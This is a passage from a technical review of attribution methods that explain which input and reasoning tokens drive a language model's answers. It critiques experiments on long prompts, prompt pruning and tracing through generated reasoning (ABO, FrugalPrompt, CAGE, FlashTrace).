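Shuffled weights are the most important addition, because any unequal weights can change a ranking and sometimes improve it by luck. In the example with the name, the noun and the comma, suppose that the answer depends mainly on the noun. The ungated signal ranks the name first, but the actual weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 put the noun first. Of the six ways to assign these weights to the three tokens, two put the noun first, three the name and one the comma. Shuffled weights would therefore rank the noun first a third of the time, while equal weights never would. To show that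 $M$ identifies the right tokens, it has to beat the average of many shuffles as well as equal weights.

The experiment should test each set of weights alone, multiplied by curvature, multiplied by masking, and multiplied by both. This would fill in the combinations that the published ablation omits or describes inconsistently, and show whether $M$ needs the other two signals.

The deletion test should run in both orders and use a different replacement for missing tokens from the one that produced $I$. The soft tests should keep the same amount of input for every version, as Huang and Chan recommend, because multiplying by $M$ changes how concentrated the scores are. For DSA, the story should come first in half of the prompts and second in the other half, so that a preference for late or early tokens gives no advantage.

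The analysis should compare the versions prompt by prompt instead of reporting only their averages. If the difference in AOPC between $M$ and its shuffled versions has a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts, 1,000 prompts give a standard error of about 0.006, which is small enough to detect an advantage of 0.02.

If $M$ does no better than its shuffled versions, its benefit comes from making the weights unequal. If it beats them but not the position averages, it has mainly corrected for position. $M$ would have to beat both to show that its weights reflect how the model uses the words of a particular prompt.

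## Long inputs and answers of many tokens

Most of the experiments so far covered explanations of one label or one target token after a fairly short text. Current models read prompts of many thousands of tokens and often write long reasoning before they answer. In a long prompt, irrelevant tokens can together receive most of the total score even though each receives very little. In a long answer, the last words may depend mainly on what the model has just written, so little of the score goes to the prompt.

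### Small scores that add up

Suppose one evidence token has a score of 0.3 and each of 1,000 filler tokens has a score of 0.0005. The filler scores add up to 0.5, which is more than the evidence token's score, even though that score is 600 times as large as any single filler token's. With 10,000 such filler tokens, the evidence token accounts for less than 6 percent of the total.

This does no harm if one needs only the top few tokens, because the evidence still ranks first, but it matters when one adds up scores. With 1,000 filler tokens, comparing passages by total score would rank the filler first. The smallest set that holds 80 percent of the total would contain the evidence token and 680 filler tokens.

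In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how much of the attribution score falls on filler. They hid a sentence with an invented password in a long unrelated text and asked the model for the password at the end. After checking that the model answered correctly, they explained its answer with seven existing methods, including attention rollout and AT2. The "hit ratio" is the share of the total score that falls on the opening instructions, the password sentence and the question.

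The table gives their results for Mistral-7B, with figures for six of the seven methods. The last two columns follow from the published shares, which imply 72 relevant tokens, and compare the average relevant token with the average filler token:

| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 10,000 tokens | Relevant ÷ filler, 1,000 tokens | Relevant ÷ filler, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
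| Equal scores | 7.2% | 0.7% | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gradient × input | 13.6% | 1.8% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| TDD | 13.3% | 4.4% | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| TokenSHAP | 15.5% | 3.7% | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| AtMan | 20.2% | 3.1% | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| Attention bias optimisation | 45.3% | 15.4% | 10.7 | 25.2 |

At 10,000 tokens, the existing methods put more than 94 percent of the score on filler tokens. The hit ratio, which is the share of the score on relevant tokens, fell because there was ten times as much text. Every method separated relevant tokens from filler at least as well as it had in the shorter text, although Zhang and colleagues describe the drop as a collapse in accuracy. Some methods did get worse on Llama-2-7B. For gradient × input, the ratio of the average relevant token's score to the average filler token's score fell from 1.7 at 1,000 tokens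 to 0.9 at 4,000.

The hit ratio also counts the opening instructions as relevant. A method that gave its entire score to the first token would therefore get 100 percent without finding the password. Counting only the password sentence would be a stricter test, especially for methods that tend to give the first token a high score.

In one example, much of the score that AT2 misplaced was on function words, punctuation and sentence breaks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing methods fail to distinguish tokens that attract attention from tokens that cause the output. Attention sinks would produce this pattern of scores.

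### Optimising an attention bias for each token

Their remedy, attention bias optimisation (ABO), adds a number $\alpha_j$ to the attention score of input token $j$ before the softmax, using the same number in every head and layer. A bias of 1 multiplies the token's weight by about 2.7 relative to the others, so an attention weight of 0.10 becomes 0.23. The idea came from tests on prompts with three contradictory passwords. The model initially gave the first password the highest probability. As the researchers raised the bias on the second, that password's probability rose from about 14 to 40 percent and it became the model's answer.

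To score the tokens, ABO searches for biases that minimise

$$-\log p(x_T \mid \alpha) + \lambda \sum_j \sigma(\alpha_j),$$

where $\sigma$ converts each bias into a number between 0 and 1. The first term rewards biases that make the target more likely, and the second penalises large ones. The intention is that only tokens that help the target keep a high bias, which then serves as their score.

The penalty as printed can't achieve this. Lowering every bias by the same amount leaves the attention weights unchanged but shrinks the penalty, which can be brought arbitrarily close to zero regardless of the differences between tokens. The scores therefore depend on where the search starts and stops. Zhang and colleagues start from random biases, take 50 to 200 steps and acknowledge that the results vary between runs.

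ABO also measures which tokens could make the target more likely, and these may differ from the tokens that actually made it more likely. If a prompt states a fact twice and the model used only the first copy, increasing the model's attention to the second copy might raise the target's probability just as much.

Attention biases can change a model's answers. The researchers took 50 school mathematics problems that a model had misread, picked the overlooked words by hand and raised their biases. The model then solved 45 of the problems. This doesn't test ABO's scores, because people chose the words.

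### Keeping only the highest-scored tokens

Pruning a prompt tests how the scores rank its tokens, which shows how much the misplaced score matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scored tokens from long question-answering prompts for Qwen3-14B. The quality of the scores made little difference until very few tokens remained. With half the tokens left, accuracy was 81.7 percent for ABO, 81.2 percent for AT2 and 79.6 percent for the gradient norm, even though the gradient norm had barely beaten equal scores in the password test. With 5 percent left, accuracy was 51.2, 36.2 and 10.1 percent, respectively.

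*FrugalPrompt* prunes prompts to save money. It scores the tokens with GlobEnc or DecompX in a small BERT model, keeps the top 80, 60 or 50 percent in their original order and sends them to a larger model. The tests covered five models and four tasks, with 1,000 examples per dataset. With GlobEnc and half the tokens, sentiment accuracy fell by only 1.5 to 3.2 points. In mathematics, accuracy fell by 43 to 69 points across both scoring methods, presumably because losing a single number can make a problem unsolvable.

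The controls kept a random half of the tokens or the lowest-scored half. The researchers ran them on one model per task. Summarisation scores are ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, and the others are accuracies:

| Task and model | Full prompt | Scores from | Top half | Random half | Lowest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, o3-mini | 0.957 | GlobEnc | 0.932 | 0.886 | 0.626 |
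| | | DecompX | 0.641 | 0.893 | 0.696 |
| Questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.880 | GlobEnc | 0.827 | 0.713 | 0.625 |
| | | DecompX | 0.774 | 0.734 | 0.670 |
| Mathematics, o3-mini | 0.961 | GlobEnc | 0.332 | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| | | DecompX | 0.533 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Summaries, GPT-3.5 | 0.282 | GlobEnc | 0.170 | 0.223 | 0.084 |
| | | DecompX | 0.241 | 0.223 | 0.192 |

In mathematics, keeping the top-scored half of the prompt's tokens worked far better than keeping a random half or the lowest-scored half, so the scores did identify tokens that matter. But for sentiment, DecompX's top-scored half did worse than its lowest-scored half, and for summaries, GlobEnc's top-scored half did worse than a random half. The control prompts were just as short, so length alone doesn't explain these losses.

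The scores reflect how much each token matters to BERT, but o3-mini may depend on different tokens. DecompX could therefore be faithful to BERT and still select poorly suited tokens for o3-mini. *FrugalPrompt* acknowledges this possible mismatch but does not measure it.

Sentiment accuracy stayed at 91.4 percent even when the researchers discarded the 20 percent of tokens that GlobEnc scored highest. The paper suggests that the model may have seen the test texts in training, but it also mentions remaining cues in the text and general knowledge as possible explanations.

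*FrugalPrompt* also derives a limit on the harm from removing a set $D$ of $q$ tokens with scores $s_i$:

$$\text{harm}(D) \le C\sum_{i \in D} s_i + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,q(q-1).$$

Here $C$ is the most harm per unit of score when one token is missing, and $\gamma$ is the most extra harm from removing any two tokens together. For the 1,000 filler tokens with scores of 0.0005 each, the first term is $0.5C$ and the second is $499{,}500\gamma$, so low individual scores don't guarantee that a long list of tokens is safe to remove. The paper doesn't estimate either constant.

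### Answers that depend on the model's own words

In a pilot with a single example, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, used AttnLRP to explain an answer that Qwen3-8B gave after reasoning about a retrieval task. The reasoning tokens received about 80 percent of the attribution score. When the reasoning was longer, they received over 90 percent, and the proportion of the marked evidence that ranked in the top tenth of prompt tokens fell from 26 percent to below 10 percent.

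The model reads its own reasoning before it answers, so a high score for the reasoning isn't an error. But explaining the answer in terms of the prompt also requires knowing where the reasoning came from. Transition weights between generated tokens make it possible to trace this.

Suppose the answer draws 0.1 of its weight from each of two prompt tokens, A and B, and 0.8 from an intermediate step. The step draws 0.9 from A and 0.1 from B. The totals are

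$$A:\ 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.82, \qquad B:\ 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.18.$$

The direct weights alone would have given A and B equal scores. The calculation is the same as in attention rollout, except that it moves from one generated token to an earlier one instead of from one layer to the next.

### Attribution graphs

Walker and Ewetz build such a graph, which they call CAGE, from any method that can score all the text before a generated token. In their experiments the units are sentences. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of sentence $j$ for generated sentence $i$, the weights are

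$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(0, s_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0, s_{ik})}.$$

The weights for each generated sentence therefore add up to one. The total influence over all routes is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}.$$

The sum has a finite number of terms because every link leads to earlier text. For any generated sentence, the prompt's entries in $Y$ again add up to one, so no attribution remains on the reasoning sentences. The paper also gives a formula for a single row that, taken literally, covers only routes with at most one intermediate sentence. If the answer depends only on step 2, step 2 only on step 1, and step 1 only on the prompt, that formula gives the prompt an attribution of zero, while the matrix formula correctly gives it one.

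CAGE sets negative scores to zero, which discards some indirect support as well as direct opposition. Suppose a step in which the model considers a wrong answer lowers the probability of the right one, with a weight of −0.5, and a clue in the prompt makes that step less likely, with a weight of −0.4. The clue then supports the right answer by $(-0.5)(-0.4) = 0.2$ through that step, but CAGE counts this support as zero.

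Walker and Ewetz discard negative scores because signed weights can grow without limit. If a sentence has raw scores of 4 and −3, dividing by their sum of 1 leaves them unchanged, and three successive links with a weight of 4 multiply to 64. They tested the choice on 100 MorehopQA questions, which require several steps of reasoning. The table gives the deletion area, where lower is better:

| Base method and model | Direct scores | Graph, positive and normalised | Graph, positive only | Graph, raw scores |
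|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, Qwen3-8B | 0.241 | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.214 |
| Masking, Qwen3-14B | 0.179 | 0.139 | 0.183 | 0.180 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients, Qwen3-8B | 0.364 | 0.351 | 0.346 | 0.354 |

Normalising the rows made a large difference for masking. For the third combination, results were slightly better without normalisation, although the paper describes the loss from removing it as consistent. Dropping negative scores made almost no difference on its own, so these results support normalising the rows much more than they support dropping negative scores.

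The main experiments used five base methods, four models and three datasets. In one dataset the model lists some of the facts in its prompt, in another it solves arithmetic problems padded with unrelated sentences, and the third is MorehopQA. CAGE beat direct scores in all 120 comparisons on two deletion measures, with average improvements of 11 to 16 percent. The gains were largest for masking and *ReAGent*, but some were tiny. On the fact-listing dataset with Qwen3-8B, for example, one method's deletion area fell from 0.185 to 0.184.

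*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) preserves opposing influence by giving every token a positive or negative score. It calculates these scores by tracing how a finite change in the input would spread through each operation in the network. On a model with standard attention, it found hidden evidence more often than Pan and colleagues' method, by 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points. The two methods differ in many other ways, but the result shows that tracing a long response doesn't require discarding the scores' signs.

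### FlashTrace

Scoring every generated token separately is slow. FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, explains a whole span of tokens at once. A head's contribution from source $j$ to target $i$ is $\alpha_{ij}v_j$, and $v_j$ doesn't depend on the target. The total contribution to a span $S$ is therefore

$$\sum_{i \in S} w_i\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} w_i\,\alpha_{ij},$$

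where $w_i$ is the weight of target $i$. The program adds up the attention weights first and handles each long vector only once. For a span of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds, while the fastest alternative took over 38 minutes. That alternative, Information Flow Routes (IFR), explains one token at a time.

FlashTrace then applies ALTI's distance measure to the summed vectors. Contributions that don't bring the sum closer to the output get a score of zero, so negative influence disappears here too. In each layer, FlashTrace divides the scores by their total plus the residual connection's score, then adds the results across layers.

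Summing contributions before measuring them can also hide influence. If a source contributes $(4, 0)$ to one answer token and $(-4, 0)$ to another, its contributions sum to zero even though it affected both tokens. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but report no harm from it in their experiments.

To trace the reasoning, FlashTrace first explains the answer. The scores of the reasoning tokens then become the weights $w_i$ of a new target span, and it repeats the calculation. If $\rho_k$ is the share of round $k$ that falls on reasoning, the prompt scores are

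$$w_{\text{final}} = w^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)} + \rho_0\rho_1\, w^{(2)} + \cdots$$

In the example with A and B, $\rho_0 = 0.8$ and the result is again 0.82 and 0.18. Unlike CAGE, FlashTrace normally stops after one extra round. If 80 percent of the score falls on reasoning in each round, the prompt has received only $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.36$ of the total when it stops.

On a task that involves following a chain of four variable assignments, FlashTrace ranked 76 percent of the marked tokens in its top tenth, compared with 25 percent for IFR. However, IFR had a slightly better deletion area, 0.102 compared with 0.110 for FlashTrace (lower is better). On MorehopQA, the deletion area was 0.128 for FlashTrace, 0.146 for IFR and 0.286 for AttnLRP.

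These prompts were not very long, at 1,024 tokens in the main retrieval tests and up to 4,096 on HotpotQA. Pan and colleagues report that FlashTrace improved with length on HotpotQA, from 0.036 at 2,048 tokens to 0.025 at 4,096. IFR improved in about the same proportion, from 0.059 to 0.040, so the gain may reflect the test more than the method.

The deletion test measures the probability of the reasoning and the answer together. With 1,000 reasoning tokens and five answer tokens, it mostly shows which parts of the prompt shaped the wording of the reasoning. Measuring the answer alone while keeping the original reasoning wouldn't work either, because the model could often get the answer from that reasoning. A better test would have the model write new reasoning after tokens are deleted from the prompt.

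### How far back to trace

The extra rounds contributed almost nothing to FlashTrace's deletion results. On MorehopQA, the area was 0.127 with no extra rounds, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three. A second measure, which also penalises scores out of proportion to their effects, improved from 0.209 to 0.205 with one round and returned to 0.209 with three. The paper nevertheless says the first round significantly improves faithfulness. FlashTrace's lead over IFR on this dataset must come mainly from treating the answer as one span.

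A version that uses more compute, tracing every reasoning token separately with IFR's weights, reached 0.116, well below the 0.146 of IFR's direct scores. Tracing can therefore help when it preserves the differences between tokens.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Tracing the Evidence* that a short trace can miss key evidence. Their method, VTRACE, explains models that read both images and text. It adds up influence along all routes, keeping only positive contributions and giving longer routes less weight. In one example, the key evidence was an officer's cap in a picture divided into 176 patches. The patch with the cap ranked 164th by direct influence, 51st by its strongest route and 2nd by VTRACE's total.

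In the same paper, researchers outside HETA's original team tested it on MMStar, a set of questions about images. When ranking image and text tokens together, HETA had a deletion area of 0.245, where lower is better. *ReAGent* had 0.325, attention rollout 0.273, IFR 0.222, FlashTrace 0.204 and VTRACE 0.180. HETA did slightly worse than rollout when the researchers restored the top tokens instead of deleting them. This supports HETA's advantage over *ReAGent*, but not a large advantage over methods in general. The methods had to explain whole reasoned responses in this test, whereas HETA explains one token at a time.

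*Tokengeist* looks for the original source of information in conversations with AI agents by tracing each turn back to earlier turns. On the TauBench dataset, tracing raised the proportion of marked source turns found with plain average attention from 18 to 87 percent. It also improved the results of a text-similarity score that uses nothing from inside the model, from 39.8 to 76.5 percent. Much of the gain therefore comes from following the chain of turns, regardless of which weights are used.

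### Errors along the chain

Each link adds its own error. If the method in the example split the step's weights 0.6 to 0.4 instead of the correct 0.9 to 0.1, the totals would be 0.58 and 0.42 instead of 0.82 and 0.18. The error of 0.3 in the step becomes 0.24 in the result because 80 percent of the answer's weight passes through the step.

This growth in error has a limit if the weights for each generated token are normalised to add up to one, but no such limit otherwise. If the absolute errors in each token's weights sum to at most $\varepsilon$, those in the final scores sum to at most $\varepsilon$ times the average number of generated tokens on a route from the answer to the prompt, counting the answer. This average is 1.8 in the example. If 90 percent of each generated token's weight is on earlier generated tokens, the average can reach about ten, and an error of 0.05 per token can grow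 to 0.5.

Small weights on filler also accumulate. Suppose each of ten steps assigns 5 percent of its weight to filler and passes the rest to the previous step. The filler then receives $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 percent, of the total. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), which traces reasoning through attention between tokens, warns that its graphs may become noisier in very long contexts and suggests adapting the method for 16,000 tokens or more.

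Even perfect weights can give a wrong total if a step combines several pieces of information. Suppose a model writes "Lena's boat is in Bergen", taking the name from one prompt sentence and the place from another, and then answers "Bergen". A graph of sentences might correctly record that half of the step's content came from each prompt sentence and that the answer came entirely from the step. It would then give both prompt sentences 0.5, although only one supplied the place. A graph of tokens could track the name and the place separately, but it would have many more links to estimate.
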